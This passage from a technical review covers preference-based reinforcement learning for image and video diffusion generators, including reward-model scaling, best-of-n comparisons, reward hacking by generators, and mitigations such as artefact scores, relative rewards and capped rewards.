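The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the term with $Z(c)$ cancels. What remains still contains probabilities of whole pictures, and Diffusion-DPO replaces these with prediction errors. For a picture $x$ with added noise, let

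$$e(x) = \lVert v - v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert v - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

which is negative when the trained network predicts the picture better than the original does. In this notation for flow models, with a constant $\kappa$ that absorbs $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\,e(x_w) - e(x_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Training lowers the error on the preferred picture relative to the error on the rejected one. The training objective includes the comparison with the original generator, so $\kappa$ serves as the drift penalty.

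This approach avoids the risk of over-optimising against a reward model, but it still inherits the weaknesses of the labels. If annotators preferred a sharp picture to a blurry one that followed the prompt, the generator learns that preference directly. The pairs are also usually fixed in advance and often come from other generators, so nobody judges the new kinds of pictures that appear during training. In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, this approach barely changed either score. Weng and colleagues list preference refinement alongside reinforcement learning in recent video pipelines, so it remains in use as one stage among several.

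### Which methods are in use in 2026

Group-relative methods now dominate. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rapid growth since mid-2025 in work building on Flow-GRPO, including work on video, 3D and speech. Flow-GRPO is also the baseline for newer methods. For instance, *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HPSv3 as the reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and reports faster learning than Flow-GRPO.

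*DiffusionART* (2026) argues that Flow-GRPO is inefficient because it has no way to identify which denoising steps contributed to a good score, and that DiffusionNFT is unstable without careful tuning. On the video generator HunyuanVideo-13B, DiffusionNFT and a faster variant of Flow-GRPO each needed about 12 times as many GPU-hours as the paper's method to reach the rewards they achieved late in training. Because these are training rewards, they show that the paper's method optimises the reward faster, but not that it produces better videos.

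Most of these experiments train a small add-on to the generator's weights. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe training at full scale, with separate reward models for prompt adherence, aesthetics and portraits. They combine them as

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i,c) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward model $k$. The weights $w_k$ depend on the type of prompt, so a request for a poster with text gives more weight to adherence than a portrait does.

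The Qwen team had to make several choices to keep training stable. They kept only prompts for which the original generator's pictures had clearly different scores, since the others give a weak signal. They used classifier-free guidance to make the pictures but left it out of the training loss. The generator collapsed when they used guidance for both. Without any guidance, it lost styles and celebrity faces even though its reward kept rising. They also trained mainly on the early, noisy steps, because training on all 40 steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations.

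On a public voting site, the finished generator had an Elo rating of 1193, up from 1115 for its earlier version, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons between the two. This is better evidence than a reward score because the voters had no part in the training. The gain reflects the whole process, though, including a final merge of the image generator with a separately trained editing model.

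### Larger reward models

In *RewardDance*, Wu and colleagues tested whether a larger reward model produces a better generator. They used each size of their reward model to train the image generators FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0 and the video generator Seedance 1.0. For images, the table gives a score out of 100, based on people checking whether the main elements of 240 prompts appeared in the images. For video, it gives the share of comparisons with the untrained generator that the trained version won, minus the share it lost.

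| Reward model | Pair accuracy, own data | Pair accuracy, public data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Seedance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 67.0 | 74.1 | |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28% |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41% |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49% |

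Larger reward models trained better generators, but how much size helped varied widely. FLUX.1-dev got more than half of its gain from the smallest reward model, while Seedream got most of its gain from the larger ones. The 4-billion-parameter reward model trained a much better Seedream than the 2-billion one, although it was less accurate on held-out pairs from its own dataset. It was more accurate on public data, and Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs better predicts how well a reward model will train a generator.

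Training the 8-billion-parameter model to output an explanation with each verdict also raised Seedream's score, from 81.6 to 83.6, which is more than half the gain from moving to 26 billion parameters. The score also depended on the reference picture. It was 83.6 when each new picture was compared with one of the best two of 16 earlier pictures, and 80.6 when it was compared with one of the worst two.

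*RewardDance* used a learned reward for how well an image matches its prompt, and raised accuracy on GenEval's position prompts only from 22% to 30% for FLUX.1-dev and from 43% to 52% for Seedream. Flow-GRPO used GenEval's own check as the reward, and raised accuracy from 24% to 99% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The comparison is not fair, because Flow-GRPO was trained on prompts built from the same templates as GenEval's, but it suggests that a reward that checks positions directly improves positioning much more than a learned one.

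### How many original pictures one trained picture is worth

Bhatnagar compared the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public Flow-GRPO version on 398 new prompts to test whether reinforcement learning is worth the effort compared with best-of-n. The Flow-GRPO version was trained with GenEval's automatic object check as its reward, not a model of human preference. The results therefore show what reinforcement learning can do with a fairly reliable reward, and may not hold for HPSv3 or PickScore.

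Whether one picture from the trained generator is better than a choice of several from the original depends on the kind of prompt. For 319 prompts that don't ask for a position, a person found a correct picture among three from the original generator 76% of the time, and a single picture from the trained generator was correct just as often. For the 79 prompts that ask for a position, such as one object left of another, a person found a correct picture among eight from the original generator for only 52% of prompts, while a single picture from the trained generator was correct for 92%. One person judged the original generator's pictures for each prompt in sequence, which may have favoured that generator, so the real gap on positions could be larger.

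Best-of-n also needs something to do the picking. The next table gives the share of all 398 prompts for which two automatic judges both accepted the chosen picture:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One original picture | 41.2% |
| Best of 16, chosen by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16, chosen by a VLM | 58.8% |
| Best of 16, perfect choice | 75.6% |
| One trained picture | 68.0% |

Selecting with PickScore achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement, although the 16 pictures usually included a correct one. Selecting with an eight-billion-parameter VLM, asked whether the picture matches the prompt, achieved about half. This fits the earlier finding that PickScore is poor at checking counts and arrangements.

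The automatic judges scored the VLM picker's best-of-16 selection 9.3 points below a single picture from the trained generator, but people found smaller gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks. One of the judges was an object detector, similar to the reward used in training, and it missed more of the original generator's correct pictures. Using a VLM judge alone showed no real gap, because it accepted many of the VLM picker's mistakes. The result of comparing selection with training can therefore depend on whether the judge resembles the picker or the reward.

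Zhang and Liu found the same split on GenEval's own prompts. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one picture from the trained generator matched 4 to 10 from the original. For positions, even 128 pictures from the original did not match one from the trained generator. The original never satisfied 31 of the 100 position prompts in 32 attempts, but the trained generator got these right 93% of the time. The original could draw both objects for these prompts, but when it did, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

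Their explanation is that all prompts share the same weights. The network learns nothing about arrangement from a group with no correct arrangements, but it can learn to use words such as "left of" from successes on other position prompts, and this carries over. Best-of-n can't benefit in this way because it treats each prompt separately.

Bhatnagar also found that most of the gain came from the early denoising steps. When the trained generator made the first 8 of 40 steps and the original finished the picture, 89% of the gain remained. When the order was reversed, only 30% remained. Layout forms early, so methods that pass the gradient through only the last steps, such as ReFL, may be less effective at improving positions.

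When quality doesn't settle the choice between best-of-n and training the generator, the amount of computing can. Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much computing per prompt as making one picture with a trained generator, so every 1,000 GPU-hours of training is offset after about 134,000 prompts. The Flow-GRPO version needed about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to its developers. For a small service, or for requests that no automatic check covers, best-of-n takes less computing overall, provided the picker can identify a correct picture.

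## Reward hacking, when scores rise and pictures get worse

Reward hacking occurs when a reward model's score rises but what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. For example, generators trained on HPSv2 tend to drift towards glaring colours. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes generators that put gigantic lettering over a picture when rewarded for rendering text. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training makes high-scoring pictures more likely, including those that scored highly by mistake.

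### Why good average accuracy is not enough

Even harmless random errors make optimisation look better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat a score $\hat X$ as the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an output with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

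Suppose picture quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The score then ranks about 85% of pairs correctly, and a picture that scores 5 points above average is about 4 points above average in quality. Optimising the score therefore raises quality by less than it raises the score, but quality keeps rising.

Quality falls only if the errors are larger among the highest-scoring pictures. Suppose one picture in 10,000 contains a pattern that wrongly adds 10 points to its score. About one test pair in 5,000 would include such a picture, so the error could lower pair accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. In best-of-16 selection, about one prompt in 600 would have such a picture among its candidates. But training to the exact optimum with a drift penalty of $\beta=1$ makes these pictures about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rest.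 If all the other pictures have equal scores, the flawed ones become 69% of the generator's output.

Training that follows the reward's gradient leads even more directly to such errors. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that HPSv2.1 scores often rise during this kind of training while other reward scores and visible quality fall. It proposes making the reward model more robust without retraining it.

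Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the whole curve, in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used the labels to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The formulas that fitted best were

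$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and each method has its own pair. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The team chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

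More data seems to help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the improvement $\Delta$ that $M$ comparisons can support when the optimised model stays within a KL divergence of $K$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$ brings no benefit and risks hacking. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 9% if $p=1$, and by 20% if $p=0.001$. The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses, which is too pessimistic for a reward model that generalises. Still, the predicted growth was a good fit to language-model experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels.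 The constants may be quite different for pictures.

### Four rewards, one generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the open generator Janus-Pro separately with each of four rewards and tracked a range of other scores. The rewards were HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt (ORM), and HPSv2 combined with the detector.

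| Training reward | What improved | What got worse | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2 and aesthetic scores | Composition and match with the prompt | Vivid, oversaturated |
| Object detector | Detector score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
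| HPSv2 and detector | Moderate, steadier gains | Realism of colour | Still oversaturated |

The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPSv2 run collapsed soon after step 1,200. Scores from PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were not used as rewards, did not rise consistently in any of the runs. Janus-Pro followed similar trends with seven billion parameters instead of one billion.

Distorted objects appeared under every reward, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. A detector can reward a recognisable racket even if nobody could play with it. To test whether scorers notice such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with visible artefacts and one without. A tie counts as half a correct answer:

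| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 is close to guessing, given a margin of error of about 7 points with 202 pairs. The detector and ORM have similar accuracy because they give most pairs equal scores, though they score the clean picture higher in about three quarters of the rest. In training, HPSv2 would therefore often push the generator towards distorted objects, while the detector and ORM would mostly fail to push it away from them.

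It is less certain that training made the distortions more common. ArtifactReward's scores did not rise meaningfully during the four runs, which shows that training failed to remove artefacts but not that it added them. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the pictures, all four rewards raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism score, with HPSv2 raising it from 0.355 to 0.452. The evidence of harm is clearer for the larger Janus-Pro.

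### A separate score for artefacts

ArtifactReward, the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose, is a question put to the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its score is the probability of the answer "no" when the VLM is asked whether a picture contains artefacts:

$$R_{\text{artefact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The team started with a simple question and about 200 labelled pictures. An automatic procedure then revised the question while leaving the VLM unchanged. In each round, it collected the pictures the VLM got wrong, proposed new wordings in response, and kept those that best separated the clean pictures from the flawed ones. After several rounds, the question mentioned irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

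Adding ArtifactReward to training had these effects on the WISE scores of the larger Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 with ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector with ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
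| HPSv2 and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| Both with ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPSv2 alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic than the original generator's. ArtifactReward raised realism above the original level but made the pictures somewhat less attractive, probably because the colours became less intense. These differences are large, but an automatic judge measured them. The 80% accuracy may also be somewhat too high if the test pairs overlap with the pictures used to choose the question.

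With ArtifactReward, the new target is a picture in which one particular VLM detects no artefacts. A generator could reach it by drawing hands correctly or by hiding them behind a table. ArtifactReward also scores the picture without the prompt, so it can't check which oddities the user asked for. The generator could therefore learn to avoid drawing a human body with a bear's head, even when a user wants one.

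### The same labels, a different hack

Cleaner preference labels might not prevent hacking, because hacking also depends on the network that learns from them. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, but used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as the base instead of a VLM. Their model adds a tiny amount of noise to a finished picture, passes the picture and the prompt through the generator's network, and turns features from four layers into a score. It is about as accurate as HPSv3 on HPSv3's own test set, at 77.6% against 76.9%.

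The team then used each reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, under matched settings that included a small drift penalty. Artefacts became visible around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and spurious details built up. The pictures converged on a style that the reward model scored highly, and they followed the prompt less closely.

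Other faults differed between the runs. The HPSv3 run increased saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. The DiT-Reward run kept the overall structure better but muted the colours and added unrequested faces. Yang and colleagues suggest that a generator's network encodes more about how objects are built, and a VLM more about how to follow text. The results fit this explanation, but one run with each reward model cannot rule out others.

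The DiT-Reward run also shows a curve like the one in language models. DiT-Reward's own score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of the pictures had peaked, so a developer who watched only the training score would have missed the best time to stop. Averaged over 18 checkpoints, GPT-5 rated the DiT-Reward pictures at 7.41 and the HPSv3 pictures at 7.18, compared with 7.29 for the generator before reward training. By GPT-5's ratings, then, HPSv3 training made the pictures worse on average, though Gemini rated them slightly above the original generator's.

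### Combining rewards

If reward models have different errors, a picture that exploits one model's errors may score badly on another. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on GenEval's object check alone very soon led to missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. Adding a human preference score kept the requested objects and brought back richer scenes.

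In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine reward models on inpainting, where a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. They used each reward model to choose the best and worst of several candidates, then trained the generator on those pairs. HPSv2 favoured bright, vivid and intricate pictures, while PickScore favoured the opposite. Which bias helped depended on the generator. BrushNet already makes vivid pictures, and training with PickScore raised its GPT-4 rating on one benchmark from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPSv2 raised it only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and HPSv2 helped it slightly more, raising its rating from 83.9 to 84.7, compared with 84.2 for PickScore.

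An ensemble of the reward models came close to the better choice in both cases, with 82.2 and 84.6. This is useful because developers may not know in advance which bias suits their generator. But Yuan and colleagues later found that the ensemble also led to reward hacking, and that calibrating the scores against one another reduced the problem further.

Simply adding scores together can work badly. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tried several weighted sums of four rewards, and joint performance still deteriorated severely during training. They blame loss functions of the form

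$$\mathcal{L} = C-\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,c)$$

in which all prompts share one upper bound $C$, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The value of $C$ cannot be the problem, since a constant doesn't affect the gradient. A better explanation is that this loss has no stopping point, so training keeps pushing even when a prompt's pictures are as good as they can get.

Their method sets a separate target for each prompt. It generates 50 pictures and keeps those that no other picture beats, where beating means doing at least as well on all four scores and better on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new pictures towards those of this set. GPT-4o checks for early signs of hacking and removes the reward model responsible. Later in training, the remaining reward models can raise the target.

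Human experts preferred the resulting pictures to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons, and to those from one of the weighted sums in 80%. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the separate targets contributed. Only 17% of the pictures beat the original on all four scores, so the rewards still conflicted most of the time. A combined target can still reward faults that its reward models share, such as the rigid, front-facing people in both runs by Yang and colleagues.

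### Scoring one picture under two descriptions

Another way to deal with a colour bias is to subtract it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. Their method, SRPO, scores the same picture twice, with different control words added to the prompt:

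$$r_{\text{rel}}(x,c) = r(x,\ \text{"realistic photo"}+c) - r(x,\ \text{"CG render"}+c)$$

If a reddish tint adds the same amount to both scores, its effect cancels out. In the earlier notation $r(x,c)=a(x)+m(x,c)$, the general appeal $a(x)$ disappears, as it does in CrossPairs. A bias that depends on the control words remains. For example, if the reward model associates realistic photos with red, SRPO will still make pictures redder.

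The team trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Annotators then rated pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale:

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Realism rated excellent | Overall rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.289 | 67.8% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 65.6% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 58.5% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
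| Same optimiser as SRPO, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 66.8% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 66.5% | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The three methods with an ordinary reward raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered human ratings, which is clearly reward hacking. SRPO left the HPSv2.1 score unchanged, but human ratings improved greatly. The comparison using the same optimiser suggests that most of this gain came from SRPO's relative reward. In a separate test without the relative reward, training only on the last quarter of the noise levels made pictures oversaturated, too smooth or poor in detail more often than training only on the first quarter. This may make ReFL, which trains on late steps, especially vulnerable.

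The new target is the difference between two phrases as the reward model represents them. It works best for words that are common in the reward model's training data. "Cyberpunk" is rare there, and training towards it produced grid-like artefacts. The developer also has to choose the phrases, and phrases that favour photographic realism may improve a portrait but won't suit a user who wants a flat cartoon.

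### Capping the reward

SRPO changes what the reward favours but not how far to pursue it. Target-Aware Bounded Optimization (TABO), which Weng and colleagues developed alongside GARM, reduces the incentive once a picture reaches a level typical of real examples. It replaces the raw score $R$ with

$$B(R) = -\eta\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(T-R)/\eta}\big)$$

The target $T$ is the 75th percentile of the scores that the reward model gives to real examples with the attribute. The width $\eta$ is half the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles. The slope of $B$ determines how much a further point of raw score is worth:

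$$\frac{dB}{dR} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T-R}{\eta}\right)$$

With $T=4$ and $\eta=1$, an extra point is worth about 0.98 at a score of 0, 0.5 at a score of 4, and 0.02 at a score of 8. The team compared TABO with unlimited maximisation in training a video generator to produce a stronger anime style:

| Version | Style strength (percentile) | Clips with clear motion | VBench average | VideoScore2 average |
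|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3 | 21.2% | 0.617 | 3.88 |
| Unlimited reward | 69.5 | 12.0% | 0.577 | 3.91 |
| TABO | 68.7 | 14.5% | 0.589 | 4.00 |

TABO kept 92% of the gain in style and scored better on both quality measures than training with an unlimited reward. The differences are fairly small, though, and both versions had less motion than the original. In image tests with the oil-painting and vintage-faded styles, quality declined late in training with the unlimited reward but not with TABO.

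Group-relative training can undo the cap. If four clips all score far above $T$, the cap might shrink the gaps between their scores by a factor of 100, but dividing by the group's standard deviation then enlarges them by about the same factor. Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a scale that stays fixed during each stage of training, and raise $T$ in steps from the level of the generator's own pictures to that of the real examples. Compared with ordinary Flow-GRPO, this method produced a stronger anime style (71.7 against 67.2) and twice the share of clips with clear motion, but slightly lower aesthetic and consistency scores. Because the method also weights the denoising steps differently, the cap may account for only part of the change.

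A cap limits how much a generator gains from an exploit, but an exploit can still be the easiest way to reach the cap. Setting $T$ also requires real examples of the desired result. These are easy to find for oil paintings, but it is much less clear which real pictures should define "good enough" for general human preference.

### Tiny differences and pairwise win rates

The division by the standard deviation has another effect. Suppose a reward model gives four pictures scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. The mean is 0.3015 and the standard deviation is 0.001118, so the advantages are

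$$\frac{-0.0015}{0.001118},\quad \frac{-0.0005}{0.001118},\quad \frac{0.0005}{0.001118},\quad \frac{0.0015}{0.001118} \;\approx\; -1.34,\ -0.45,\ +0.45,\ +1.34$$

In the earlier example, scores 0.001 apart produced the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The generator is therefore updated just as strongly even if the 0.001 differences are only noise or a slight bias towards saturated colours. *Pref-GRPO* calls this an "illusory advantage". *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) identifies the same problem and shows examples in which CLIP and HPSv2.1 give different pictures for one prompt almost identical scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two outputs, normalisation preserves only which one scored higher.

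*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates. A VLM compares the pictures in a group of $G$ two at a time, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}[x_i \succ x_j]$$

The method then normalises the win rates in the usual way. If the VLM ranks four pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. So win rates do not remove the amplification, and they can increase it. With scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.400, ordinary normalisation gives the three weakest pictures nearly equal advantages, between −0.60 and −0.55. Win rates spread them from −1.34 to +0.45, so training encourages the third picture although it is barely better than the first.

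What could help is a better judge. Comparing two similar pictures directly may be more reliable than comparing two scores produced separately. The results are certainly good. The table gives scores for FLUX.1-dev on UniGenBench, a test of prompt adherence that the same paper introduces and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks:

| Training reward | Overall | Logical reasoning | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
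| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 31.0 | 33.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 32.1 | 34.4 |
| Win rates | 69.5 | 44.1 | 47.1 |

Training on HPSv2 scores made the pictures oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward scores made them unnaturally dark. The model trained on win rates showed neither fault. It also had the highest ImageReward, PickScore and aesthetic scores, none of which served as a training reward. But the win rates came from a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it chooses. The change of reward model alone could explain much of the improvement, especially on logical reasoning. Training on win rates computed from HPSv2 scores would show how much the switch from scores to win rates contributes.

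*ReinDriveGen* (2026) provides some separate support from generated driving scenes. With all other training settings unchanged, training on pairwise win rates produced vehicles with better shapes and textures than training on individual scores. The comparison covered only five scenarios, such as a car rolling over, and relied on visual inspection.

When the reward is a win rate, the generator is trained to make pictures that beat the others in their group, however bad those are. If the judge consistently favours darker pictures, the darkest one wins every comparison, so training will keep making the pictures darker.

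## When average taste overrides the user's request

A reward model can fail a user even when it works as its developers intended, because it scores what most people like above what the user asked for. A user may want a blurry party photo, a frightened face or an ugly caricature, which most people would score badly. This problem differs from reward hacking, which makes pictures worse even by the developers' own standard.

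### Asking for an unpleasant picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested reward models on prompts of this kind. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and picked two to four visual qualities for each, such as lighting, colour or detail. For each quality, they took the description of a bad rating from VisionReward's guidelines for annotators. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then rewrote the caption to ask for those faults. A generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt, and each reward model scored both pictures under the rewritten prompt.

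One rewritten prompt is for a noisy, badly lit picture without background detail. HPSv3 gave the picture that fits this prompt a score of 0.17 and the ordinary picture 11.56. With a gap this large, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that practically everyone would choose the ordinary picture. Both scores are for the same prompt, so any offset specific to that prompt cancels out when they are compared.

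The table shows how often each scorer chose the picture that fits the rewritten prompt better. The last three columns come from a separate test with faces.

| Scorer | Unpleasant qualities | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% | | | |
| GPT-5-Chat, prompted | 85.3% | | | |
| PickScore | 85.1% | | | |
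| HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2 | 83.5% | | | |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| MPS | 70.6% | | | |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 does worse than guessing, while CLIP and BLIP are nearly always right. Guo and colleagues conclude that even small models can understand these prompts and that preference training causes the failure, but the study's design supports only part of that conclusion.

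Qwen3-VL supplied both the prompts and the reference labels, which is somewhat circular, but its labels agreed well with human ratings (weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers removed pairs that Qwen3-VL labelled as ties, so the rest are probably easier than average. However, they counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the ordinary picture, which may make its 85.3% slightly too low.

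A bigger problem is that nearly all the correct answers are on one side. The paper gives each scorer's accuracy $A$ and its F1 score $F$, which measures how well it finds the pairs where the unconventional picture is the right answer. From these, the share of all pairs in which the scorer correctly chose the unconventional picture is

$$\frac{F\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F)}$$

CLIP's accuracy of 0.913 and F1 score of 0.954 imply that it correctly chose the unconventional picture in 90% of pairs. That picture must therefore be the right answer in at least 90% of pairs, so a rule that always chose it, without reading the prompt, would do about as well as CLIP. BLIP's reported accuracy and F1 score can't both be right, since together they would require the ordinary picture to be the right answer in more than a third of pairs. A better test would check whether CLIP and BLIP switch to the ordinary picture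 when given the ordinary caption.

HPSv3's result holds despite this objection. It chose the ordinary picture in about 60% of the pairs where the other picture fitted the prompt better. But the gap between CLIP's 91% and HPSv3's 38% doesn't measure the effect of preference training on HPSv3, because its base model, Qwen2-VL, wasn't tested. The paper's claim that reward models in general do very poorly is also too strong, because PickScore matches the labels as often as GPT-5-Chat does.

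The test with faces is more convincing because anger is not a technical defect, and because the researchers edited the same face to look happy, angry, afraid or sad, which kept most other things constant. When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 still scored the happy one higher 81% of the time. A conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues gives HPSv3's scores for one such face: 14.60 when happy, 12.80 when sad, 11.40 when angry and 10.60 when afraid.

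### Generators trained on preference scores

Guo and colleagues also gave ordinary and rewritten prompts to ten generators. If a generator carries out the request, its picture should score much lower on conventional quality than the picture from the ordinary caption. The table gives that drop according to HPSv3, with both pictures scored under the ordinary caption, and according to a separate judge that rated only the qualities in question:

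| Generator | Further training | Drop, HPSv3 | Drop, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 3.17 | 1.09 |
| PrefFlux | Pref-GRPO, with win rates | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| DanceFlux | DanceGRPO | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 5.18 | 1.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO, object check | 4.93 | 1.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 2.78 | 1.12 |
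| Nano Banana | Not comparable | 9.35 | 3.26 |

The two trained versions of Stable Diffusion make the cleanest comparison because they share a starting point and training method but differ in the reward. Training on the object check barely changed how far the generator went, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't cause the problem. Training on PickScore nearly halved the drop measured by HPSv3 but reduced the drop measured by the judge by only 14%, so measuring the effect with another preference model may exaggerate it.

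DanceFlux shows a large effect on both measures. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. BLIP's score for how well a face showed the requested anger fell from 0.51 with FLUX.1-dev to 0.27 with DanceFlux, while the score for happiness rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

Preference training doesn't always have this effect. FLUX Krea, another preference-trained relative of FLUX.1-dev, carried out the unpleasant requests better than FLUX.1-dev did. Guo and colleagues suggest that it started from a less processed version and had lighter training. Google's Nano Banana did best of all and also makes good conventional pictures, so a generator can do both.

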